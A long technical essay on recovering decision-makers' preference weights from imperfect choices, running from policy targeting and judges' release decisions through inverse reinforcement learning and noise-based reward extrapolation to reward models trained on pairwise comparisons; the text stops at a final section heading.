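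This analysis assumes that the programme's designers expected the effects that researchers later measured. They could not have known those effects, which come from a survey two years after the programme began. The poverty score was a formula that approximated which households had low incomes. If the designers believed that every household would gain equally, the first column of the table would give their welfare weights, which would strongly favour indigenous households. The same ranking therefore supports opposite conclusions about the designers' values, depending on what effects they expected.

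Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their estimates as the values consistent with the policy. They suggest showing the estimates to policymakers, who could then change the policy if the implied values were not their own. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, the median respondent put more weight on children's health than the programme implied.

Having many households doesn't solve the problem either. One formula produced the whole ranking, apart from a few changes after community meetings, so any misjudgment in the formula is a systematic error.

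### Testing for mistaken predictions

Some records of decisions can show that a chooser's predictions must be wrong, even when the chooser's weights are unknown. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for such errors and applied it to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants awaiting trial. The city asks judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

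A judge with accurate beliefs would release a defendant when the risk was below a threshold that depends on how the judge weighs a missed court date against needless detention. The test allows these weights to differ between judges and to depend on, say, the defendant's race and age. It also allows judges to have information that isn't in the data. But it requires that some recorded characteristics, such as previous missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk.

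Suppose that among defendants of the same race and age, 40% of the high-risk people a judge released failed to appear, while at most 30% of the low-risk people the judge detained would have done so. If the judge released only people below some threshold of risk and detained only people above it, the threshold would have to be at least 40% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the detentions. No threshold can be both, so the judge must have ranked some defendants wrongly.

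Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have appeared, but other judges' decisions put an upper limit on how many would have failed to. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each court and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a low-risk group, and 9% of the group are released and fail to appear. The 10% they detain could add at most 10 percentage points, so if everyone were released, the failure rate for the whole group would be at most 19%. Now suppose a stricter judge releases 60% of such defendants, and 7% of the group are released and fail to appear. The 40% this judge detains can account for at most the other 12 percentage points, so their failure rate is at most 30%.

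Rambachan tested whether the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each, had accurate beliefs about defendants' risk. A statistical model trained on other judges' cases divided defendants into ten levels of risk. After correcting for the number of tests, Rambachan rejected the hypothesis of accurate beliefs for 20% to 32% of the judges, depending on which characteristics could affect the judges' weights. These judges reacted too little to the difference between the defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risk.

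The test can't fully separate beliefs from weights. Suppose a judge releases defendants when the odds of a missed court date seem to be below k, where k reflects the judge's weights. If the judge thinks the odds are twice what they really are, they will release people only when the true odds are below k/2. A judge with accurate beliefs and half the value of k would do the same, so a judge who exaggerates all odds by the same factor passes the test. Rambachan can only measure how much a judge's exaggeration differs between groups with the same k, because k then cancels out.

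A judge can fail the test and still be better than random. Suppose a judge sees only the recorded characteristics, applies the right threshold 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. This judge releases a fifth of a group with a 50% risk and detains a fifth of a group with a 10% risk, which is enough to fail. But the judge makes the better decision more than half the time in each group, so the median condition holds.

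Apparent mistakes may also come from gaps in the record. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined a sample of decisions in Harris County, Texas, that its models could not explain. Each decision involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or details that judges mentioned but the dataset lacked. Rambachan's test allows for unrecorded details that bear on whether a defendant will appear in court, but not for those that make detention more harmful, such as the defendant being a child's only carer.

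### Learning trade-offs from past launches

Companies often run experiments before launching a change, and many changes improve one measure of performance but worsen another. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes this problem in Amazon's supply chain, where a policy might improve customer experience but require more investment. The paper proposes giving each measure a weight and launching a policy when its expected benefits, after costs, are larger than those of going back to the old one. The company must then choose the weights, and its managers may disagree about them.

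One option they discuss is to learn the weights from past launches. Each decision rules out the weights under which it would have been wrong, as with the perfect editor, and any weights that survive every decision represent the company's overall preference. Ng and Imbens point out that there may be no such weights. Suppose a company launched a policy with effects of (1, −3) on two measures and rejected one with effects of (1, −1). The launch requires the first measure's weight to be more than three times the second's, but the rejection requires it to be less than the second's.

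They also object that if all the company's past decisions were bad, the inferred weights would be bad too, and following them would not help the company recover.

This objection holds when the median condition fails. Suppose managers make the right decision 70% of the time on every kind of policy. With enough varied launches, maximum score estimation would find the right direction of the weights, and a company that used those weights would make better decisions than the managers it learned from. But if managers consistently undervalue customer experience, for instance because its benefits take longer to appear, the inferred weights will undervalue it too.

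The way a company reads its experiments can create such a bias. Ng and Imbens say that Amazon's supply-chain teams traditionally looked at each measure separately and relied on statistical significance. Under that approach, a change in a very noisy measure will rarely affect a launch decision. Someone who later inferred weights from those decisions would conclude that the company cared little about that measure, even if the reason was that changes in it were hard to estimate.

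The analyst also has to decide which estimates managers believed. Ng and Imbens use results from earlier experiments to shrink the estimates from new ones. They tested this on data from 20 experiments, shuffled so that the true effects were zero. For one measure, shrinking the estimates cut the average squared error from 16,800 to 20. The same launch decision could therefore imply very different weights, depending on whether managers trusted the raw estimates or discounted them.

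No published study seems to have recovered a company's or policymaker's weights by assuming only that its decisions were better than random. Launch records would suit such a study because the effects vary continuously and the analyst can see the same estimates as the managers. The main difficulty would be getting enough decisions. Liu, Liu and colleagues found a typical error of 14 degrees even with 1,000 choices. For a company that values two measures equally, an error of that size would put the estimated ratio of their weights at about 0.6 or 1.7 instead of 1.

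Existing applications assume more about the choosers than that their decisions are better than random, or use information beyond those decisions. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026), researchers inferred planners' trade-off weights from 50 past production plans at the chemical company Dow. They assumed that the planners' decisions reflected the right objective, but also discussed the results with an expert planner and refined the model in response. This kind of check could reveal a bias that can't be detected from the plans alone.

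*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers combined several short-term measures into one, choosing the weights from effects measured in past experiments rather than from past decisions. They then used 123 past tests to check that using the new measure to decide what to launch would produce larger gains in the company's main long-term goal. Past managers' mistakes don't directly affect these weights, but the approach works only if the company already agrees on that goal.

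### Weights that outperform past decisions

In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka (2026) takes another approach to learning from flawed decisions, looking for weights whose best option is at least as good as the past decision on every outcome. Most methods look for weights that make past decisions appear optimal or nearly optimal. When the decisions are poor, those methods produce compromise weights that partly reflect the mistakes.

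Under candidate weights, the method finds the highest value among all available options and the highest value among those at least as good as the past decision on every outcome. The penalty for those weights is the difference between the two values, which is zero when one of the highest-value options matches or beats the past decision on every outcome. The method searches for weights that minimize the average penalty.

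Kitaoka compared this penalty with the usual one using three optimisation methods on five kinds of problem. The new penalty did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The gains were largest on an artificial packing problem in which the past decisions were optimal solutions with some items removed at random. The simplest of the three methods found weights that outperformed every past decision in 76% to 98% of runs, depending on the size of the problem, compared with at most 16% under the usual penalty.

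This answers Ng and Imbens's objection when bad decisions are wasteful, meaning that another option would have been at least as good on every outcome and better on some. It doesn't help when the decision-maker made the wrong trade-off. Suppose the editor wrongly picks B at x = (1, −1), where draft A is more accurate but less clear. No other option is at least as good as B on both qualities, so Kitaoka's method finds weights that make B the best choice, just as the usual methods do. When one draft is better on both qualities, it scores higher under any positive weights. For choices between two drafts, the method therefore adds nothing to the inequalities the observer already had.

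Kitaoka's guarantee also concerns performance rather than the true weights. It assumes that some weights would outperform the decision-maker on every problem. If the learned weights outperform the decision-maker on all past problems, they will probably do so on most new ones. For two outcomes, at most ten candidate solutions per problem and 1,000 past decisions, the guarantee limits failures to about 8% of new problems, with 95% confidence.

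Very different weights can meet this standard. Kitaoka proves that for one class of problems, which includes dividing ten staff among several teams, equal weights reduce the penalty to zero whatever the past decisions were. If a manager's past plan left two people idle, some plan that assigns all ten gives every team at least as many people as before. Under equal weights, all plans that assign everyone have the same total value, so this plan is among the best. Equal weights therefore meet the standard even if the manager considers one team far more important than the others.

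## Demonstrations of behaviour over time

Inverse reinforcement learning works from demonstrations, in which each decision changes the options that come next. It describes a task by its possible situations (states), the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each new state. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward counts if it arrives one step later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The observer sees a policy in action and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

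### Why even perfect behaviour fits many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated this problem formally in 2000. According to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell already acknowledged that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the person acts perfectly.

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. When the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns nothing and is therefore optimal. Zero reward is thus consistent with any behaviour, and so is any other constant reward in a task that never ends. An observer who assumes only that the person acts optimally can't rule these rewards out.

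After the observer excludes constant rewards, other, less trivial ambiguities remain. Perfect behaviour shows which policy is best, but not how the others compare. Skalse and Abate prove that in every task with more than one state or more than two actions, some pairs of reward functions have the same best policies but rank the remaining policies differently. This difference matters if the best policy later becomes unavailable.

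### What beating a random policy reveals

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of outcomes, as in the editor's case. Write φₜ for the list of outcomes produced at step t. The feature expectations of a policy π are the average discounted amounts of each outcome that it produces:

μ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so the value of the policy is w·μ(π). If a demonstrator does better than a policy that picks actions at random, then

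w·(μ_demonstrator − μ_random) > 0

This is the coin-flipping inequality applied to whole courses of action instead of single choices. Because the inequality is strict, it excludes zero weights, but it still allows half of all directions for the weight vector.

A small example shows how a second environment helps. An editor has two hours to improve a research article. Polishing for an hour adds 3 points of clarity. Checking the sources takes the first hour and adds nothing by itself, but it lets the editor spend the second hour correcting errors, which adds 4 points of accuracy. An editor who polishes first has too little time left to check sources and correct errors, so the second hour also goes to polishing. The same editor also revises a beginners' guide, which has fewer errors, so correcting them adds only 2 points of accuracy. For now, we set γ to 1 so that there is no discounting.

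| Course of action | Accuracy and clarity gained, article | Accuracy and clarity gained, guide |
|---|---|---|
| Check sources, then correct errors | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Check sources, then polish | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Polish twice | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Average when choosing at random each hour | (1, 3.75) | (0.5, 3.75) |

If accuracy has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, the editor does best by checking and correcting the article (value 8) and polishing the guide twice (value 6). Suppose the editor does this. The observer assumes only that the editor does better than the random policy in each environment.

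For the article, the difference in feature expectations is (3, −3.75), so w₁ > 1.25w₂. This sets no upper limit on the accuracy weight and allows the clarity weight to be negative. More articles of the same kind would only repeat the inequality. For the guide, the difference is (−0.5, 2.25), so w₁ < 4.5w₂. Together, the two inequalities imply that both weights are positive and that w₁/w₂ is between 1.25 and 4.5. If the observer could assume the editor was perfect, the range would be 1.5 to 3.

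Only some differences between environments help narrow down the weights. A second article in which corrections were worth 5 points would lead to the same choices and a weaker lower limit. The observer must also analyse each environment separately, because averaging them gives only w₁ > 0.6w₂.

Varying the environment can help under stronger assumptions. According to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Amin and Singh proved that demonstrations from a suitable family of environments can resolve the ambiguity, with the number needed growing only logarithmically. Such results assume that the demonstrator is trying to earn the reward and is good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can establish this.

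### What a model of mistakes adds

Under Boltzmann rationality, the frequency of mistakes gives information about value, as it did for single choices. In a task with several steps, the value of an action has to include its consequences, so the usual version assumes that the person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards.

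For the article, checking sources has Q = 8 and polishing has Q = 6. After checking, correcting errors has Q = 8 and polishing has Q = 3. If β is 0.5, the editor checks sources 73.1% of the time and, after checking, corrects errors 92.4% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 1 and 2.5, which give the observer two equations:

- 0.5 × (4w₁ − 6w₂) = 1
- 0.5 × (4w₁ − 3w₂) = 2.5

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. An observer who didn't know β could still find the ratio of the weights, because it depends only on the ratio of the two log-odds. One environment is now enough to determine the weights' ratio, whereas knowing only that the principal beat the random policy there gave a lower limit of 1.25.

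Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward can instead be any function of states and actions, Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves exactly two kinds of ambiguity about it. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. For example, the reward function might give the editor 5 points for reaching the state "sources checked" and deduct 5 points in the next hour. The two cancel, so the editor's choices don't change.

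The other ambiguity arises when outcomes depend on chance. If a source check succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 regardless of the outcome has the same average as a reward of 101 for success and −99 for failure, so the editor would behave identically under both.

Neither ambiguity changes how policies rank in the environment where the observer learned the reward, but either can change the ranking completely in a new environment. If source checks start to succeed 49% of the time instead of 50%, the first reward function still gives an average of 1, but the second now gives −1. Likewise, the bonus and the deduction no longer cancel if the discount factor changes. Because these hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the environment can matter. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the transition probabilities, the possible rewards include some that are as far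 apart as their measure allows. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided actions affect what happens next.

Fixed weights on a few known outcomes remove most of this freedom. If value consists only of accuracy and clarity, the observer can't add a bonus for having checked the sources, but must rely on that list of outcomes being complete. A neural network that scores every state isn't restricted this way, so it could fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail elsewhere.

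### When people depart from the model

Nobody follows the exponential formula exactly, so it matters which departures from it are harmless. Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for unrestricted rewards. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the optimal policies if the person takes every action at least sometimes and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The second requirement is the sequential version of the median condition.

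Ranking all policies correctly requires much more. The person must be Boltzmann-rational, and the analyst can be wrong only about β. If the analyst assumes perfect behaviour, any departure from that assumption may lead the analyst to misidentify even the best policies.

An action counts as best here if it leads to the highest value when the person makes no mistakes afterwards. Sensible people allow for their own future mistakes, so they may choose a different action. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a slower direct train because they might miss a connection on a faster route.

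The same thing can happen to the editor. Suppose that after checking the article's sources, the editor corrects errors only 55% of the time and otherwise goes back to polishing. Checking is then worth 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 3 = 5.75, slightly less than the 6 from polishing twice, so an editor who knows this will usually polish from the start. An observer who assumes the editor would always correct errors after checking will conclude that 4w₁ < 6w₂. This implies that w₁/w₂ is below 1.5, which excludes the true ratio of 2.

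The observer can avoid this mistake by using the record to see what happens after the editor does check the sources. Checking leads to average gains of (2.2, 1.35), and comparing this with (0, 6) correctly puts the ratio below 2.11. So in a sequential task, an observer who uses the median condition should compare the futures that the person can realistically expect. This also assumes that the person knows their own habits.

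Impatience can produce the same pattern. If the editor discounts the second hour's results by half, checking and correcting is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, while polishing twice is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. An observer who doesn't know about the impatience will again conclude that the editor cares less about accuracy. Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the discount factor, or in the account of how actions change the state, can lead to a very large error in an unrestricted reward. They note that behavioural research suggests people discount hyperbolically, with a discount rate that changes with the delay, so standard methods probably use the wrong kind of discounting as well as the wrong rate.

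They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward. This result is less worrying than it sounds because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything. Two such people can have opposite preferences and still behave almost identically. An analyst who rules out near-indifference avoids the cases used in the proof.

Large departures from perfect behaviour interfere less with inferring rewards when the analyst can learn how the behaviour relates to the rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a model on behaviour with known rewards and showed it gestures in which a demonstrator reached towards a goal but never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a measure of how close it came to the goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Imitating the gestures directly scored zero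 or less. The method worked better when behaviour was consistently far from optimal than when it was so noisy that different goals produced similar movements.

### Declaring how bad a demonstrator can be

Kim and colleagues ask analysts to declare limits that measure each demonstrator against the best policy instead of a random one. Limits of this kind can make a demonstrator's mistakes informative even without a model of those mistakes.

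Suppose an editor always checks the article's sources, then corrects errors 75% of the time and polishes otherwise. This editor's feature expectations are (3, 0.75). Scale the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. If the editor falls short of the best policy by at most 0.5, both of these must hold:

- 4w₁ − (3w₁ + 0.75w₂) ≤ 0.5, comparing the editor with one who always corrects errors
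- 6w₂ − (3w₁ + 0.75w₂) ≤ 0.5, comparing the editor with one who polishes twice

The ratio of the weights must therefore be between 1.36 and 2.5. The upper bound comes from the editor's mistakes, because if accuracy mattered more, the loss from leaving a quarter of the articles uncorrected would exceed the declared limit. If we knew only that this editor beats the random policy, we could conclude that the ratio is above 1.5, but we would have no upper bound.

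The editor's true shortfall is 0.42. If the analyst had declared a limit of 0.3, the inequalities would have left only one possible ratio, 1.5, which is wrong. The analyst could easily mistake this for a precise answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true limits may be unknown and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. That requires some measure of performance other than the demonstrations.

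The main theoretical result is that no demonstrator has to be nearly perfect. A demonstrator rules out a wrong reward if they are close to the declared limit under the true reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. Demonstrators with different strengths can therefore rule out different wrong rewards.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts. In one experiment, each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward, so zero would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method, which chooses the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often,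 and these demonstrators often took the long way round.

A second experiment used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 70% of comparisons on average, compared with 32% for the standard method and 50% for chance. In both experiments, the demonstrators' gaps in knowledge were complementary. If all of them had missed the same shortcut, adding more demonstrators would not have revealed it.

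Even a small set of possible rewards may contain useless ones, such as a constant reward. Kim and colleagues handle this by choosing the reward in the set that maximises the demonstrators' advantage over a clearly worse policy, such as a random one. The better-than-random inequality only requires this advantage to be positive. For the editor with the limit of 0.5, the advantage is 2w₁ − 3w₂, which is largest at a ratio of 2.5. The rule avoids constant rewards, but here it picks one end of the range, and nothing in the record favours that end over the true ratio of 2.

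### Watching someone who is still learning

People often give demonstrations before they know what they like. A new user of a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so their early choices may be no better than random. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person's choices in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

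One assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run. Regret is the additional total reward the learner would have gained by following the best policy from the start, and the assumption requires the average regret per choice to shrink to zero. It allows any pattern of mistakes that meets this condition, even if the learner does very badly at first.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then learn the preferred action in each state, but in general nothing else about the rewards. Their proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. This learner has no regret both if that action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and if all actions have equal rewards. No observer can tell these cases apart, so in at least one of them the observer's reward estimates stay wrong by a fixed amount, however long the record becomes.

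Finding a good action is easy by comparison. The observer can predict that the learner's previous action is the best one. When there is only one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's regret. If that regret is 100 after 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most about 0.01 per choice on average.

The observer can infer more under stronger assumptions about the learner. If the learner's estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, and the learner follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β at every stage, the observer can infer the rewards from the overall frequencies. For example, if the user picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the reward for thrillers exceeds that for comedies by ln(2)/β, or 0.69/β, and the reward for comedies exceeds that for documentaries by ln(3)/β,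 or 1.10/β. Early exploration distorts these figures, but its influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error still shrinks to zero. The guarantee is weak when the learner rarely takes some actions, because a small error in a low frequency changes its logarithm a lot.

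In the negative result, each action's reward is a separate number, but fixed weights on outcomes would link these rewards. If an editor eventually learns the best action in many different situations, their choices provide as many inequalities as a perfect chooser's would, and the ratio of the weights must satisfy all of them. With enough varied trade-offs, the preferred actions alone could determine that ratio.

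### Adding noise on purpose

A single record of behaviour gives one comparison with a random policy. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced in 2019, creates more comparisons. It trains a neural network to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy choose actions at random on a growing share of steps and assumes that noisier versions are worse. It learns a reward function that ranks the less noisy runs higher, and trains a new policy to maximise that reward.

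In the article example, if the editor who always checks and corrects instead chooses at random half the time in each hour, the average gains fall from (4, 0) to about (2.25, 2.06). Assuming this half-random behaviour is worse than no noise gives w₁ > 1.18w₂, and assuming it is better than complete noise gives w₁ > 1.35w₂, which raises the lower limit on w₁/w₂ from 1.25. More noise levels could raise that limit to 1.5 at most, and they would not give an upper limit. Noise can produce any number of ranked runs, but they all start from the same habits in the same environment.

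The added assumption is also stronger than being better than random. A robot that gets stuck in a corner, for instance, might do better with a little random movement. Brown and colleagues checked the assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The policies trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration's true score in eight of the nine tasks. The table shows five of them.

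| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |

These are the best results from three training runs. The Q*bert score came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, D-REX did much worse than the demonstrator, and a simple reward for staying alive worked better.

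The demonstrators were partly trained AI agents, not people, which may have made the problem easier. An agent halfway through training on the true score has already been pushed towards everything that affects that score. D-REX ignores features that are equally common at all noise levels, which makes sense if the demonstrator was trying to control everything that mattered. But if an editor never notices clarity and the task doesn't force a trade-off with accuracy, noise will leave clarity unchanged, and D-REX will give clarity no weight. The method also fits its rankings with the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula, so it still relies on assumptions about the link function.

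Later methods adapt the idea. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long adversarial tasks, where people struggle to rank two runs that show different parts of the task. It also warns against assuming a fixed curve for how performance falls with noise, since the wrong curve could bias the inferred rewards. *PROF* (2025) uses noise to choose between reward functions that a language model has written as code. It favours those that score expert demonstrations above noisy copies, and leaves the last step of each copy unchanged because noise there could turn a failure into a success.

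*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between demonstrators in place of artificial noise. It assumes that everyone's record mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in unknown proportions that differ from person to person. A classifier learns to guess who produced each action, and the pattern of its guesses separates the actions into two groups. The records don't show which group is the good one, the same ambiguity as with the perverse editor, so the method needs at least one answer from an expert.

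With that help, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the good policy. The method can therefore learn from demonstrators who are mostly wrong, provided that their mistakes have the assumed common source and someone can identify a good action.

### Choosing when many rewards remain

Most reward-learning methods pick one of the possible rewards and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of possible rewards and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across that set. Different kinds of evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons between two courses of action, can together narrow the set.

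Suppose the observer wants to estimate how much better one policy is than another. The possible rewards give a lowest and a highest value for the difference. The midpoint is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is half the width of the range.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. Given six pieces of evidence about her preferences, the strength of her preference for always steering right over always steering left could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Using the midpoint, 0.2, as the estimate limited the error to at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have led to an error of 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the evidence didn't settle which policy Alice preferred, and reporting only one reward would have hidden this.

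The same approach can guide a decision. After watching the editor revise the article and the guide, the observer knows that the ratio of the weights is between 1.25 and 4.5. For a new pair of drafts with x = (1, −2.5), A's advantage is between −0.56 and 0.36 if the weights add up to 1. Publishing B risks a loss of at most 0.36, compared with 0.56 for A, so B is the safer choice, and the true weights also favour it.

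However, the answer depends on how the observer fixes the overall size of the weights, which the inequalities don't determine. If the clarity weight is set to 1 instead, A's advantage is between −1.25 and 2, and A becomes the safer choice. The possible ratios are the same in both cases, but the second convention gives more importance to the possibility that accuracy matters a great deal. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1, which is also a convention unless the observer knows the true scale. An observer who wants to minimise the worst possible loss therefore has to choose how to compare losses under different weights, because the demonstrations don't determine this.

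## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

An annotator who marks the better of two responses faces the same task as the editor choosing between two drafts, so each condition for recovering the editor's weights has a counterpart in RLHF. The two main differences are that developers usually collect only one mark per pair and usually fit a neural network instead of a few weights. Fitting a network causes much more trouble than collecting only one mark.

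### The conditions for linear weights

Developers sometimes freeze a language model and train only a linear layer on top of it. The reward is then a weighted sum of the frozen model's features, and x is the difference between the two responses' features. Manski's theorem applies here as follows.

| Condition in the editor's case | Counterpart in RLHF | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The better draft wins more than half the time on every pair | Annotators pick the better response more often than not, for every pair and every prompt | Annotators may share a blind spot |
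| Equally good drafts win equally often | Annotators do not favour the response in one position | Shuffling the responses evens this out |
| No score is a fixed combination of the others | The features vary separately across the responses shown | If more detailed responses are always longer, no comparison separates detail from length |
| An outcome that matters varies continuously, which produces near-ties | Some pairs trade one quality for another at close to the principal's own rate | One response may be better on everything, or the two may hardly differ |
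| The weights are the same on every pair | The same trade-offs apply to every prompt | An error may matter more in medical advice than in a limerick |

One mark per pair is enough here because every pair tests the same weights. The observer can count how many marks each candidate direction agrees with, even without learning how often A would beat B on a particular pair.

Responses are finite strings of text, so no feature is truly continuous. But there are so many possible responses that feature values can be very finely spaced, like the accuracy ratings in steps of 0.01 that narrowed the editor's ratio to between 1.98 and 2.02.

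To recover the principal's outcome weights from the weights on a model's features, the observer needs to know how those features measure each outcome. Suppose the observer knows that one combination of features, a, measures accuracy and another, c, measures clarity. The editor's reward weights are then 2a + c, and the observer can read off a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity. Without those measurements, the observer can use the linear layer to rank responses but can't tell how the editor trades accuracy against clarity.

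### What a neural network leaves open

A flexible network can give any score to any response. Suppose three responses to a prompt rank A, B, C from best to worst. The scores 2, 1 and 0 give this ranking, but so do 2, 1.9 and 0. If we assume only that annotators are better than random on every pair, both sets of scores are possible whether annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time or 99%. Unlimited comparisons would therefore reveal only how the reward ranks the responses to each prompt.

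Kallus reaches the same conclusion about the median condition. A flexible function can change shape in many ways without changing which response scores higher, so it is generally impossible to identify a reward up to scale if it is much more complex than a linear one.

Linear weights avoid the problem because they connect the pairs to each other. Comparisons of behaviour over time can be connected in a similar way, since the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards at each step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied annotators who compare such sequences without error. These comparisons determine every reachable reward up to overall scale in some environments, but reveal little more than the order of the rewards in others. Boltzmann noise would make the comparisons more informative,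 but Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not.

Pairwise comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much, which is a problem when a change to the model improves some answers and worsens others. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), model A avoids a dangerous medical error, worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from such comparisons alone.

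They also show that training produces trade-offs of this kind. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Average performance on 100 test comparisons improved, but the model fit 27 of them worse than before training.

The impossibility proof allows the principal to have any preferences across prompts. If the principal instead has fixed weights on known outcomes, comparisons can settle trade-offs between prompts. Suppose model A's medical answer is 3 points more accurate, and each of model B's two better answers is 1 point clearer. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, A gains 6 and B gains 2, so the principal prefers A. The observer could learn the 2:1 ratio of weights from comparisons on other prompts, as long as the weights are the same for every prompt.

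The Bradley–Terry model also estimates the sizes of reward differences from comparisons, but it bases them on how often each response wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model would treat removing an obvious spelling mistake as just as important as removing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would prefer the improved response in both cases. This confuses how consistently people prefer an improvement with how much weight they give it, the same error that made clarity look 5.4 times as important to the editor as accuracy.

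Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such answers, which took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is partly because the test was to predict amounts of money, which only the first model had been trained on. The payments were hypothetical, and the method requires people to report accurately how strong their preferences are, which is a much stronger requirement than picking the better response more than half the time.

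### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, so any scores that put the responses in the right order lead to the same choice.

Training a policy with a penalty needs more. The penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the original model's. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, connect this kind of training to economists' models of discrete choice and give the formula for the best policy:

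new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y and λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, but the scale of the rewards matters, because the formula depends on the ratio r(y)/λ.

A developer can instead set a limit on the KL divergence and adjust λ until the policy reaches it. If the rewards double, λ doubles too, and the policy stays the same. Kallus uses this to avoid learning the reward's scale.

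The table gives an example with three responses that the original model produces equally often. The fixed penalty is λ = 1, and the budget, about 0.27, is the divergence of the policy in the first row.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Best-of-n choice if all three appear | Policy with a fixed penalty | Policy with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | A | 67%, 24%, 9% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 4, 2, 0 | A | 87%, 12%, 2% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
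| 2, 1.9, 0 | A | 49%, 44%, 7% | 51%, 45%, 4% |

The budget corrects the rewards in the second row because they are exactly twice those in the first. It can't correct the third row, where the reward for B is wrong relative to the other two rewards.

If rewards are linear in known features, the median condition and enough variety among the pairs are therefore sufficient for training with a fixed budget. The comparisons determine the direction of the weights, and so every reward up to one common scale, which doesn't matter when the budget is fixed. Kallus notes that results for maximum score apply directly in this case. If a network has learned only the order of responses for each prompt, its scores may not share a common scale. They could be too far apart on one prompt and too close together on another, and since the budget is an average over prompts, training would use too much of it on the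 first prompt.

### Learning the order

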